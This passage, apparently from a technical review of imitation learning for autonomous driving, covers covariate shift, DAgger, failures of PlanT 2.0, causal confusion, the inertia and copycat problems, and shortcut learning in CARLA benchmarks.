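where ρ is greater than 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert never deviates in this direction, so its demonstrations do not reveal the sign of ξ. Close to the path, any smooth policy reacts roughly in proportion to the deviation, u = kx. The deviation is then multiplied by k + ρ or by k − ρ at every step. Whatever the value of k, at least one of these has a size of ρ or more, so a correction that works for one sign makes the deviation grow for the other.

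The theorem applies to smooth policies that react only to the current state, are either deterministic or add the same random noise in every state, and are trained without knowledge of the system's dynamics. Other policies can avoid the problem. In simulations of one such difficult system, ordinary behavior cloning drifted more and more even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, drifted less. Action chunking, which means executing several predicted actions before observing the state again, reduced the drift further with chunks of four or eight actions.

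This does not mean that a driving policy's error must grow exponentially, because engineers know well how a car responds to steering, and many policies leave the steering to a separate controller. More relevant to the design of training data, the same paper also shows that the error of smooth, deterministic behavior cloning grows at most linearly with the number of steps if the expert reliably corrects disturbances and its demonstrations are spread around its usual path. A rule-based expert that takes nearly the same path every time does not provide that spread.

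### Why the guarantees do not cover new traffic

All of these results assume that the policy drives in the same environment that produced its training data, and that environment includes other road users. DAgger collects the states that the policy reaches among the training traffic, so ε_N does not account for states that only different traffic would create.

Suppose DAgger has reduced a policy's error rate to 0.001 per step in ordinary traffic, but the rate is 0.05 when a van pulls out at an angle absent from the training data. Even if the policy recovered from each mistake immediately, it would make four on average over 80 steps with the van nearby, compared with 0.08 over 80 steps in ordinary traffic.

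Recovery is also harder in such traffic. Braking half a second late usually means a firmer stop in ordinary traffic, but it can remove the last escape path when another vehicle is steering toward the ego vehicle. Adversarial traffic can therefore increase u as well as the error rate. Running DAgger among adversaries would extend the guarantee to those adversaries, but a search program such as KING can then look for others.

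### Failed recovery in PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker and colleagues put PlanT 2.0 into states that its expert had not demonstrated. In one test, they moved the ego vehicle closer and closer to a construction site that blocked its lane. From a moderate distance, the planned path led safely into the next lane. From close up, the vehicle needed a steeper lane change, but the planner produced nearly the same gradual one, which ran into the obstacle.

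The training data explain this well. PDM-Lite, the expert, changes lane in nearly the same way every time, and only a few types of scenario require a lane change. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planner mostly memorized the expert's trajectories. The planner also does not receive the ego vehicle's speed as input, which may contribute because the right steepness depends on speed as well as distance. The test does not measure how often the planner gets this close to an obstacle when it drives by itself.

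In complete drives, PlanT 2.0 sometimes grazed an obstacle while passing it, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The expert, PDM-Lite, uses the same controller and does not have this problem, so the fault must lie in the planned path. PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, which it can do safely because it follows its own plan precisely. A network that copies the path with an ordinary, small prediction error hits the obstacle before any later plan can correct it. This can happen even when the starting position is familiar.

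After a collision, PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating and hit something else. Its training data contain only successful drives, so no sample shows what to do once a crash has happened or has become unavoidable. Gerstenecker and colleagues also removed samples in which another vehicle hit the stationary ego vehicle, a type of collision that CARLA does not penalize.

CARLA's rules can reward a vehicle for driving on after a collision. A vehicle that pushes its way out may complete the route, whereas one that waits for the scenario to time out risks an infraction for blocking the road, which can end the run. But each further collision lowers the score. On Bench2Drive, a second vehicle collision cuts a completed route's score from 60 points to 36. Tests that stop at the first collision, as KING's search does, cannot reveal whether a policy keeps driving after one.

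### Augmentation with shifted and rotated positions

PlanT 2.0 made these errors although its training included a standard remedy for covariate shift. The training program moves the ego vehicle slightly to one side of its recorded position, turns it slightly, and recalculates the positions of all objects from the new viewpoint. The target is usually still the path the expert drove, so the model is trained to return to that path. Recalculating the viewpoint is simple geometry when the input is a list of objects, but with camera images it requires an additional camera or an artificial view.

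*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early network that steered from camera images, was already trained on shifted and rotated views. A related method, DART, adds noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's real corrections. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) instead adds random noise to the speed and previous controls that the policy receives as input. The paper argues that each additional input of this kind makes the training data sparser, because more combinations of values remain unseen.

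Shifting and rotating the ego vehicle leaves several kinds of state uncovered. Other road users keep their recorded positions and speeds. In the notation of Mehta and colleagues, the method adds small values of eₓ, the ego vehicle's own deviation, but leaves e_y, the deviation of its surroundings, at zero. It therefore does little to prepare a policy for traffic that behaves in a new way.

The shifts are also small and do not change the timing of the expert's actions. If the expert always starts its lane change 20 metres before an obstacle, moving the ego vehicle half a metre sideways does not produce an example of a lane change that starts at eight metres, which is the kind PlanT 2.0 lacked. The method also cannot produce examples of what to do after a crash. It weakened but did not remove a shortcut in which PlanT 2.0 treats its own rotation as a sign that the road is clear.

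Kieto's September 2026 study examined how the range of demonstrations affects closed-loop driving in CARLA. A program listed the starting points in two towns, found the possible maneuvers at the next junction, and let CARLA's autopilot drive each route for 30 seconds. It kept a recording only if the autopilot made one of those maneuvers. The released policy, a small network with 1.36 million parameters, learned from 448 of these recordings, about 3.3 hours of driving.

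This policy drove alone on the road for hours without a collision, including on routes that were not in its training data. It makes 20 decisions per second, so if it could not recover from mistakes, even one error per 1,000 decisions would usually end the drive within a few minutes. Kieto also saw the policy leave the lane or the road and steer back. The recordings contained no deviations that large. Their starting positions varied by only 0.25 metres to either side and their headings by 3 degrees.

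It is unclear how much the wider range of demonstrations contributed to this. Kieto reports that a policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving already followed the road but collided in roughly one run in ten. The training data then changed in several ways at once, and Kieto did not compare policies that differed only in the range of their demonstrations. The recovery results are observations from the author's own runs, without a count of successes and failures.

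The input may also have made recovery easier. The policy receives points along the centre of the nearest lane, calculated from the vehicle's true position, and these mark the way back even after the vehicle has left the road. The training data had no traffic, and the autopilot braked in only 2 percent of the samples. Such a policy may return to its lane reliably and still have almost no basis for reacting to a vehicle that cuts in.

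### Failed turns without adversaries

LaWanle, published in November 2026, shows that current models can also fail to correct small errors in ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues tested the models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators, and the table gives the percentage of scored turns that each model passed. The table includes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane-keeping model they retrained.

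| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| openpilot, original | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| openpilot, after DAgger | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The six released models averaged 36 percent, with large differences between simulators. WA-JEPA had the best single result, 68 percent on HUGSIM, but passed only 9 percent of the turns on AlpaSim.

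To find where the turns went wrong, Gao and colleagues let the models drive each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. Some starts were half a metre to one side, and others were 3 degrees off in heading or 1 metre per second too fast or too slow. The models corrected most of these errors on the approach, and differences in heading and speed had largely disappeared by ten metres before the junction. Even so, most models had mixed results on between 23 and 41 percent of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others.

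The passing and failing drives began to differ inside the junction. Before the entrance, the failing car's heading was further from the human driver's than the passing car's was in 42–63 percent of the pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres past the entrance, it was further off in 82 percent.

Gao and colleagues then took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entrance. When they rotated it in the direction each model was sensitive to, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, the retrained openpilot model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Shifting the car by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs.

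They also tried to rescue failed turns by rotating each plan to compensate for the car's current heading error. This rescued 36 of 71 turns across several models, although the typical correction was less than 2 degrees. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued three. The models had planned the turn roughly right but did not correct a small heading error.

The cars were close to the human path when these failures began, so a large drift from it cannot explain them. At the first wrong plan of a failed turn, the median distance from the path was between 0.23 and 0.52 metres, depending on the benchmark, compared with more than 0.8 metres in turns without failures. The models may lack practice with heading errors inside junctions in particular, but Gao and colleagues did not establish what in the models causes the weak correction.

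### DAgger and recovery data on the same turns

Gao and colleagues tested whether training could fix the problem, using openpilot's lane-keeping model, which is not designed for turns at junctions. They kept its image-processing layers fixed and trained 5 percent of its parameters. Training on recorded human driving, including shifted positions, raised the share of turns it passed on AlpaSim from 19 to 51 percent.

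In the DAgger stage, the model drove through simulated scenes. A program with access to the map labelled the states the model reached with a path back to the correct lane. The share of turns passed rose to 76 percent. It also rose on Odyssey and HUGSIM, two simulators not used in this stage.

The labels account for only part of the increase. When Gao and colleagues left out the samples with a path back to the lane, the share fell by 9 points on AlpaSim and by 14 and 15 points on the other two benchmarks. The DAgger stage had also added a rule-based speed limiter, which did not affect the turns. It had also added states without a target path, for which training only penalized plans that left the road or came too close to other road users.

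Next, they continued training the model on recovery data, which they made by deliberately pushing the car off its line at junctions and labelling the way back. A control model trained for the same number of additional steps without new data. On 27 AlpaSim turns with such a push, the model with recovery data drove 23 without incident, and the control drove 14. On turns without a push, the model with recovery data did no better than the control on any benchmark, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower.

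Part of the reason was that the model had learned to find its way back by following the navigation route it received as input. When the researchers moved that route sideways, the model's plan moved by 38 percent of the shift, compared with 17 percent for the control. On Odyssey, the route can lie metres away from the correct lane at corners. Of the 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before this training, it drove only 2 cleanly afterwards, but 11 when it received an accurate route. These results come from a single training run, but they suggest that the recoveries in Kieto's study may have come from following the lane points, which always showed the correct way back.

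The DAgger labels in this experiment covered only the path back to the lane. The model still set its own speed, subject to the limiter, so the labels did not teach it when to brake or yield. At-fault collisions ended 22 percent of the retrained model's turns on Odyssey, compared with 4–11 percent for the six released models. The difference is partly because the retrained model reached nearly every junction, while the released models never reached 16–40 percent of the turns and so had fewer chances to collide there.

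## Staying stopped and repeating past actions

After a policy stops at a red light or behind a queue, it has to start again once the road is clear. Some cloned policies instead stay stopped on an open road until the test times out. The usual explanation is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on misleading inputs such as its own low speed or recent actions.

### Why more input can make a policy worse

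*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of causal confusion. Two hypothetical networks of the same design learn from the same drives. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked.

Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the network with the full view can predict most of it from the brake indicator alone, and its error on recordings is low. On the road, the indicator stays dark until the network itself brakes, so the network does not brake when a pedestrian steps out. The network with the masked view cannot see the indicator, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well despite having less information.

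The difference is between observing the indicator and intervening on it. In the recordings, the probability that the expert brakes when the indicator is on, P(brake | on), is close to 1. If someone switched the indicator on by hand, written do(on) in causal notation, the expert would ignore it. An expert who brakes 10 percent of the time would continue to do so, which means P(brake | do(on)) = 0.1. Behavior cloning fits the observed probability, but when the policy drives, its own actions change the inputs, so the probability under intervention is the one that matters. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can get the probabilities under intervention right only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's actions.

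To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simple tasks: MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they drew the previous action on the screen as a small number. The networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations with or without this addition. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the game score.

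An earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, showed the same pattern. Two policies of the same design received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, it covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the policy without the history did better on every driving measure.

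### Finding the causes by intervention

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions, so de Haan and colleagues collect new evidence. With n input factors there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The 30 factors they used in Pong give about a billion sets, too many to train a separate policy for each. Instead, they train one network on inputs with some factors hidden by a random mask, and they also give the network the mask. The network then acts as a different policy for each mask.

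The method looks for the right mask either by letting the network act with different masks and comparing the total rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the masked policies disagree most. A linear model then estimates from these trials how much each factor helps.

In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trials with rewards were enough to identify the true causes and come close to the performance of a policy without the misleading input. Expert queries also helped, and took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper for similar rewards. In the Atari games, only the trials with rewards worked.

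The method requires each factor to carry only one kind of information. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that every factor mixed several kinds, performance dropped. They did not test the method in driving, where testing masks that hide the wrong factors could cause many simulated crashes. Still, the experiments support the diagnosis, because the policies improved once they stopped using the previous action.

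### The inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues identified a form of causal confusion involving the car's own speed, which they call the inertia problem. They give their policy the speed as an input because a single image does not show whether the car should accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. But in the recordings, a stationary car almost always remained stationary, so the policy can learn that zero speed calls for zero throttle. Once the car has stopped, a policy that has learned this applies no throttle, so its speed input stays at zero and it continues to apply none.

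An example with invented numbers shows why ordinary training favors this rule. Suppose an expert's recording has 10,000 frames, ten per second, and includes ten stops at red lights. Each stop lasts 100 frames. The light is red in the first 99, and in the last it is green and the expert presses the throttle. Two policies match the expert whenever the car is moving but differ when it is stationary:

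| Policy when stationary | Wrong frames out of 1,000 | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Never accelerates | 10 | Stays at the first red light forever |
| Follows the light, but misreads it in 2 percent of frames | 20 | Restarts almost at once, with an occasional brief tap on the throttle at red |

The useless policy makes half as many mistakes on the recording and agrees with the expert on 99.9 percent of the 10,000 frames.

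Neither a different loss function nor more data of the same kind would help much. If a network used only the speed, its best output for a stationary car under an absolute-difference loss would be the median action of the stationary frames, which is zero throttle. Under a squared loss, it would be the average, which is 1 percent of the throttle the expert uses to start and probably too little to move the car. Ten times as many similar recordings would contain 100 restarts and 9,900 frames of waiting, so the rule would remain just as accurate.

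### What NoCrash showed

Codevilla and colleagues built NoCrash, a benchmark in CARLA, to measure such failures. The policy drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal within a time limit and without a collision above a set force. Running a red light does not end an episode. The training data excludes one of the two towns and two of the six weather settings.

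To counter inertia, their policy has an extra output that predicts the car's current speed from the image alone. This trains the layers that process the image to extract visual evidence of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights, so that the policy depends less on the speed input. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with and without this output, after training on 10 hours of driving.

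| Conditions | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | Empty | 92 | 97 |
| | Regular | 72 | 83 |
| | Dense | 28 | 42 |
| New town and weather | Empty | 66 | 90 |
| | Regular | 54 | 56 |
| | Dense | 13 | 24 |

Inertia does not explain the low scores in dense traffic. In the training town, collisions ended more than half of the dense episodes, while timeouts ended only about 1 percent. Speed prediction helped most in the empty new town, which had no moving obstacles, but Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars fail to restart. Predicting speed may also have improved the image features in general, so the gain does not directly measure how much inertia it removed.

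In some conditions, more training data made the car more likely to stay stopped. Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without applying the throttle for at least eight seconds before the timeout, and the share of such failures grew with the amount of data. In the new town with new weather and no traffic, going from 10 to 100 hours of training data raised timeouts from 4 to 42 percent of episodes and cut the success rate from 91 to 55 percent. With regular traffic in the same town and weather, timeouts rose from 6 to 28 percent.

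The effect varied, and in the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, timeouts fell from 13 to 8 percent with the larger data set. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of diversity in the recordings, which all came from one town. Another reason may be that a green light looks different in an unfamiliar town and weather, while zero speed is the same number everywhere. A policy that no longer recognizes the light can therefore still apply the rule about speed.

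In the empty new town with new weather, the policy trained on 100 hours of data crossed 78 percent of lights on red, compared with 64 percent for the policy trained on 10 hours, so the stuck cars were not simply more careful at traffic lights.

### The copycat problem

A policy that receives several past images can infer its own motion from them, including whether it is stationary, without a speed reading. From that motion it can infer its previous action. Repeating this action is often an accurate prediction, so a policy may learn to do that instead of responding to the road. Wen and colleagues described this as the copycat problem in 2020.

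In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much the expert's actions change in the 100 hours of CARLA driving recorded by Codevilla and colleagues. The squared difference between successive actions was below 0.001 in 69 percent of samples and at least 0.1 in only 9 percent. A policy that repeats the previous action is therefore nearly right most of the time, but it errs when the expert starts to brake or pulls away, which is when the action matters most.

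A policy that copies its past actions can keep a stopped car still, which is called inertia, or keep a moving car moving. In one reported example, a policy given past images as input stopped for a pedestrian and never restarted. In another, it crossed a junction and then failed to stop behind a vehicle.

Chuang and colleagues removed the speed input and compared several policies on NoCrash. The table gives the results in dense traffic in the training town, as percentages of episodes.

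| Policy | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 13 | 76 | 11 |
| Image history | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| Image history, more weight on sudden action changes | 42 | 34 | 25 |
| DAgger | 43 | 35 | 23 |
| Image history, previous action suppressed | 52 | 25 | 23 |

Adding past images helped overall here, unlike in the Grand Theft Auto V experiment. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, including the ego vehicle, so the policy with one image crashed in three-quarters of its episodes. The past images prevented many of those crashes but more than tripled the timeouts. Some of that increase occurred because an episode that ends in a crash cannot also time out.

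The last row shows the paper's own policy. A separate network processes the history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action instead of the action itself, so encoding the previous action does little to help it. A second network combines the result with the current image. An ordinary history policy with two networks had 24 percent success and 49 percent timeouts, which was worse than with one network, so the larger design does not explain the improvement. Timeout rates varied considerably between training runs, by 14.5 points for the basic history policy, so the ranking of the three remedies on timeouts is uncertain.

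In a more direct test, Chuang and colleagues took recorded moments in which the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving. They replaced every past image with a copy of the current one, so that the car appeared stationary. The basic history policy switched to stopping in 41 percent of these moments, although nothing on the road required it. The policy with more weight on sudden changes switched in 23 percent, and their own policy in 16 percent.

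Chuang and colleagues also report how often each policy passed a junction while the light was green: 31 percent for the basic history policy, 42 percent with the extra weight and 66 percent for their own. This is probably the share of crossings made on green, since they present it as a measure of obeying traffic lights. The basic policy would then have run a red light at about 69 percent of its crossings, which points to repeating past motion more than to staying stopped. The wording could also mean the share of green lights at which a policy drove on, in which case the low figure reflects cars that stayed stopped.

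### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues argue that none of this requires a causal explanation. They call the behavior latching, meaning that once the policy brakes, it keeps braking. If a policy has learned that the previous action predicts the next one and it brakes by mistake at a yellow light, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it brakes again. In their view, this is covariate shift caused by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs.

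Spencer and colleagues' argument depends on the definition of confounding. A confounder influences both an input and the action, and it distorts the relation between them if the learner cannot observe it. De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe this information in the experiments. They argue that with unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behavior cloning would learn what the expert does when the car is stationary and the light is green, so failure to learn it must come from too little data or too restrictive a model. They also report that cloning performed reasonably well when they repeated some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimization and other kinds of model.

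The invented recording above shows how feedback turns a tiny error into a large one. The expert spent 10 of its 10,000 frames, or 0.1 percent, standing at a green light. If the policy that never accelerates spends 90 percent of its drive there, it is in this state 900 times as often as the expert. Its error rate on the recording was 0.001, and 900 × 0.001 = 0.9, so on the road it is wrong in 90 percent of frames. Spencer and colleagues call this ratio C and use it to bound how badly a cloned policy can perform. If C is finite, the recordings contain some examples of the right action, and training can give those examples more weight without asking the expert again.

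Results from Chuang and colleagues give this view some support. Putting extra weight on moments of sudden change lowered timeouts from 36 to 25 percent without new recordings, so at least some of the information needed to restart was already in the data. DAgger, the standard remedy for covariate shift, reduced timeouts about as much as suppressing the previous action did.

Spencer and colleagues accept, however, that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. A privileged expert like the one in NoCrash can easily create one. If the expert waits for someone the camera does not show, the recording contains a stop with no visible cause, and the car's low speed becomes the best remaining predictor that it will stay stopped. More recordings of the same kind would strengthen the link between low speed and staying stopped.

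The explanations also overlap. Causal confusion describes what the policy relies on, and covariate shift describes why this reliance causes errors on the road. The test with frozen images shows that the history policy depended on apparent motion, but not whether better coverage would have removed the dependence, because a stationary car on an open road is rare in the recordings.

Chance in training also affects which habits a policy learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on identical data, changing only the random seed. One collided more often, while the other timed out more often and tended to stop when there was no danger.

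### Red lights that are not there

A car that stays stopped at a green light may have misread the light. Cultrera and colleagues examined this in 50 NoCrash episodes in which their policy got stuck at a traffic light. In each episode, they found the part of the image that most influenced the policy's decision to stop or go. They then searched the training images for the parts with the most similar internal features and checked what those parts showed.

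When the car was stuck at a green light, the most similar features came from images with a red light in 56 percent of cases, a crossing pedestrian in 18 percent, and a vehicle in 3 percent. The policy's attention was on the right part of the image, but its features for the green light resembled those for red lights. Weakening the link between speed and throttle would not correct this perception error.

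The speed input is unlikely to have produced these similarities, because the network computes the image features before adding the car's speed and previous controls, so the features depend only on the image. But the similarities do not prove that misreading the light kept the car still, because Cultrera and colleagues did not correct the features and check whether the car then drove off.

The 56 percent figure also comes from a policy already trained to avoid inertia. Its first stage predicts whether the expert is stopping for a light, a pedestrian or a vehicle, and passes the result to the stage that controls the car. In the training town and weather, a version without the first stage failed because of inertia in 17 percent of episodes in the empty town, 9 percent in regular traffic and 16 percent in dense traffic. With the first stage, the rates were 1, 1 and 6 percent. This training may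 have removed mainly the failures caused by the speed input, which would raise the share caused by perception errors. That share could be much lower in an ordinary cloned policy.

### Whether to give the policy its own speed

The simplest way to stop a policy from relying on its speed is to leave speed out of its inputs, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did in PlanT 2.0. But if its other inputs are the same, such a planner must produce the same plan at 20 and at 60 kilometres per hour, and it cannot account for its stopping distance when it plans to brake.

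To measure how much a camera policy depends on the car's speed, steering, throttle and brake values, Cultrera and colleagues replaced them with random numbers and kept the stage that predicts the reason for stopping. In the training town and weather, success fell from 98 to 82 percent with no traffic, from 90 to 50 percent in regular traffic, and from 50 to 20 percent in dense traffic. Because they replaced all four values together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of speed.

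Leaving out the speed reading is also not enough to prevent inertia. Chuang and colleagues' policies that took past images as input had no speed reading and still got stuck, because past images carry much of the same information. Their policy with a single image and no speed reading rarely timed out but crashed very often.

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar et al., 2021) treats inertia and collisions as a trade-off. A policy that presses the throttle more readily gets stuck less often but hits more cars. On 100 CARLA routes in the training town, a baseline that drove at constant speed never got stuck but collided on 71 percent of routes. DIM, an existing planner, got stuck on 40 percent and collided on 25 percent. One variant of the paper's own method had the lowest collision rate in the study, 4 percent, but got stuck on 77 percent of routes.

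Their full method did well on both measures, with 6 percent stuck and 14 percent collisions. It keeps DIM's path but sets the speed with a separate network that receives a picture of the surrounding vehicles. The method reduces this picture to 128 factors and selects those whose past values help predict the expert's speed. It selected only two, both related to nearby vehicles, mainly the ones in front.

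Samsami and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning the causes of the expert's speed. But a version that used all 128 factors had nearly the same results, getting stuck on 4 percent of routes and colliding on 18 percent. Selecting causes therefore contributed little to the drop in inertia in this town, and setting the speed from the surrounding traffic probably contributed more.

Cultrera and colleagues suspect that the remedy proposed by Codevilla and colleagues has a high collision rate because it overcompensates for inertia. Their results suggest that a policy can keep the speed input and still restart reliably if its training includes the expert's reason for stopping. This requires recordings labeled with those reasons. A simulator can supply the labels, but ordinary driving logs usually lack them.

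### Stops forced by other traffic

Adversarial traffic could trigger inertia without causing a collision. Suppose a van cuts in and brakes, the ego vehicle stops behind it in the middle of a block, and the van then drives away. The ego vehicle now has zero speed, a history of standing still, and an empty road ahead. An expert would have stayed stopped in this situation for only an instant, if at all. The policy also has to restart without a light turning green, a cue that accompanied many restarts in its training data.

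The departing van might instead help the policy restart. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that nearby movement can get a stuck car moving again, because their policy had its highest rate of inertia in an empty town. An adversary that pulls away could have this effect, but one that turns off or stops at the roadside might not.

The evidence for this kind of failure is indirect because Codevilla, Chuang, Samsami and their colleagues all used ordinary simulated traffic and did not steer other vehicles to force the policy to stop. In the closest case, the policy stopped for a pedestrian and never moved again, which shows that an ordinary road user can trigger the failure.

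A car that brakes in time and then never restarts would pass collision tests such as KING and NeuroNCAP. Samsami and colleagues counted a failure as inertia only after 15 seconds of near-zero speed, so a car that stopped 10 seconds into one of KING's 20-second scenes would not have time to meet their definition.

A direct test would have to continue after the adversary has left and measure how long the ego vehicle takes to restart. Repeating the run with a falsely high speed reading would show whether the speed input is keeping it stopped.

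### Inertia in current planners

Researchers still regard the problem as unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes inertia and copying as the best-known cases of a continuing hazard in imitation learning, called either causal confusion or covariate shift. The paper argues that each case has needed its own remedy or costly expert labels, and that nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another.

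Guo and colleagues ran their own experiments on robot arms. A small network learns from human takeovers how to correct a large model's actions. If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action, which leaves it to learn the whole task from a few corrections. The researchers solve this by withholding that input, much as PlanT 2.0 omits the ego vehicle's speed.

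Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, call causal confusion the most significant reason why planners that do well in open loop do badly in closed loop. They use the term more broadly than Codevilla and colleagues do. Earlier remedies mostly cleaned up the inputs, for example by randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. Huang and colleagues argue that the expert's path also causes confusion, because it varies with driving style and small control errors, neither of which is caused by anything in the scene.

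They therefore train the planner mainly to stay close to lane centrelines and away from the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, it reached a driving score of 78.1 and a success rate of 48.6 percent, well above a version of the same network that only imitated the expert. The new targets also give the planner explicit information about lanes and collisions, so the improvement does not show that causal confusion was the main fault.

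These scores also do not measure how often the planner got stuck. About half of the routes failed, and a failed route may have ended in a collision or with a car that never restarted. Under Bench2Drive's scoring, a car that stops permanently halfway along a route without an infraction earns 50 points, only 10 fewer than a car that hits a vehicle but finishes the route.

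## Shortcuts learned from the expert's habits and from repeated scenarios

A stopped car's low speed predicts the expert's next action because it results from a decision the expert has already made. If the expert always overtakes the same way, or the recordings contain only a few kinds of obstacle, a policy can also predict the expert's actions from cues that have little to do with safety.

### How a network learns a shortcut

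*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a network can learn by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training examples. Others also work on new examples from the same source, the usual test in machine learning. A shortcut passes this test but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works.

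One demonstration of shortcut learning used images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network sorted new images with the same arrangement correctly, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions and ignored the shapes themselves. Both position and shape fit the training labels, so more images with the same arrangement would not have shown which rule the designers wanted.

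The network's design also matters. A convolutional network would not have learned this rule about position, because it applies the same filters to every part of an image. Geirhos and colleagues add that ordinary training rewards any feature that separates the examples, and that the usual loss puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple one.

Driving data from CARLA contain many such features. PDM-Lite, the expert that PlanT 2.0 and several other policies imitate, follows fixed rules, so a policy can predict much of what it will do next from its position and heading. The standard scenarios also repeat the same layouts. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the road map from PlanT 2.0's input, its driving score on Bench2Drive was 93.3, compared with 92.4 with the map, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The planner could evidently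 solve these scenarios from the route and the list of objects.

### The vehicle's own heading as a sign of a clear road

The clearest shortcut in PlanT 2.0 appears when an obstacle blocks the ego vehicle's lane and the way around it leads through oncoming traffic. PDM-Lite waits behind the obstacle until the oncoming lane is clear, then turns out and passes. The training data include only successful drives, so they contain three of the four possible combinations of heading and traffic:

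| Ego vehicle's heading | Oncoming lane | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Occupied | Waits |
| Straight | Clear | Turns out |
| Turned toward the other lane | Clear | Completes the pass |
| Turned toward the other lane | Occupied | Almost no examples |

While the vehicle points straight ahead, the policy must account for oncoming traffic to match the expert. Once the vehicle has turned, the policy can match the expert by driving on regardless of traffic. Training would penalize this rule only if the data included examples of the expert waiting for oncoming traffic after the vehicle had turned.

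To test for such a shortcut, Gerstenecker and colleagues took four obstacle scenarios in which oncoming traffic made passing unsafe. They rotated the ego vehicle by hand, left the traffic unchanged, and read the target speed from the planner's waypoints. In all four scenarios, the target speed jumped to the regular driving speed at a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees.

The threshold may come from augmenting the training data with slightly rotated positions, which adds some examples of a vehicle waiting for traffic while turned at a small angle, but none at larger angles.

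This shortcut resembles the inertia problem, but it keeps a turning car moving instead of keeping a stopped car still. The misleading input is also harder to remove, because a planner can't steer without knowing the vehicle's orientation relative to the road.

The test covered single plans after a manual edit, so it does not show how often the shortcut causes crashes. Many of PlanT 2.0's failures on Bench2Drive occur in obstacle scenarios, but some have other causes, such as returning to the lane too early.

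### How an oncoming vehicle could exploit the shortcut

An adversary could let the ego vehicle begin to pass and then close the gap. This is an inference from the rotation test, since Gerstenecker and colleagues did not run such an attack.

Suppose an oncoming car is 80 metres from the obstacle and approaching at 10 metres per second. At that speed it would arrive in eight seconds, and the ego vehicle needs six to pass, so the policy pulls out. The oncoming car then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and arrives after 5.2 seconds. A driver who kept watching it could stop or steer back in the first second or two, so the scenario is solvable. A policy that has learned to treat its own heading as proof that the road is clear would continue the pass.

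A search program such as KING could find this attack without any information about the shortcut, because accelerating at that moment brings the two vehicles closer. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests of a particular model on the unfamiliar data it handles worst.

In a related Fail2Drive scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road while the ego vehicle is passing a construction site. The vehicle has to stop mid-maneuver, which never happens in the training data. This scenario belongs to the behavioral category, where scores fell the most, but a policy can fail it for reasons other than the vehicle's heading.

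### Steering toward the next target point

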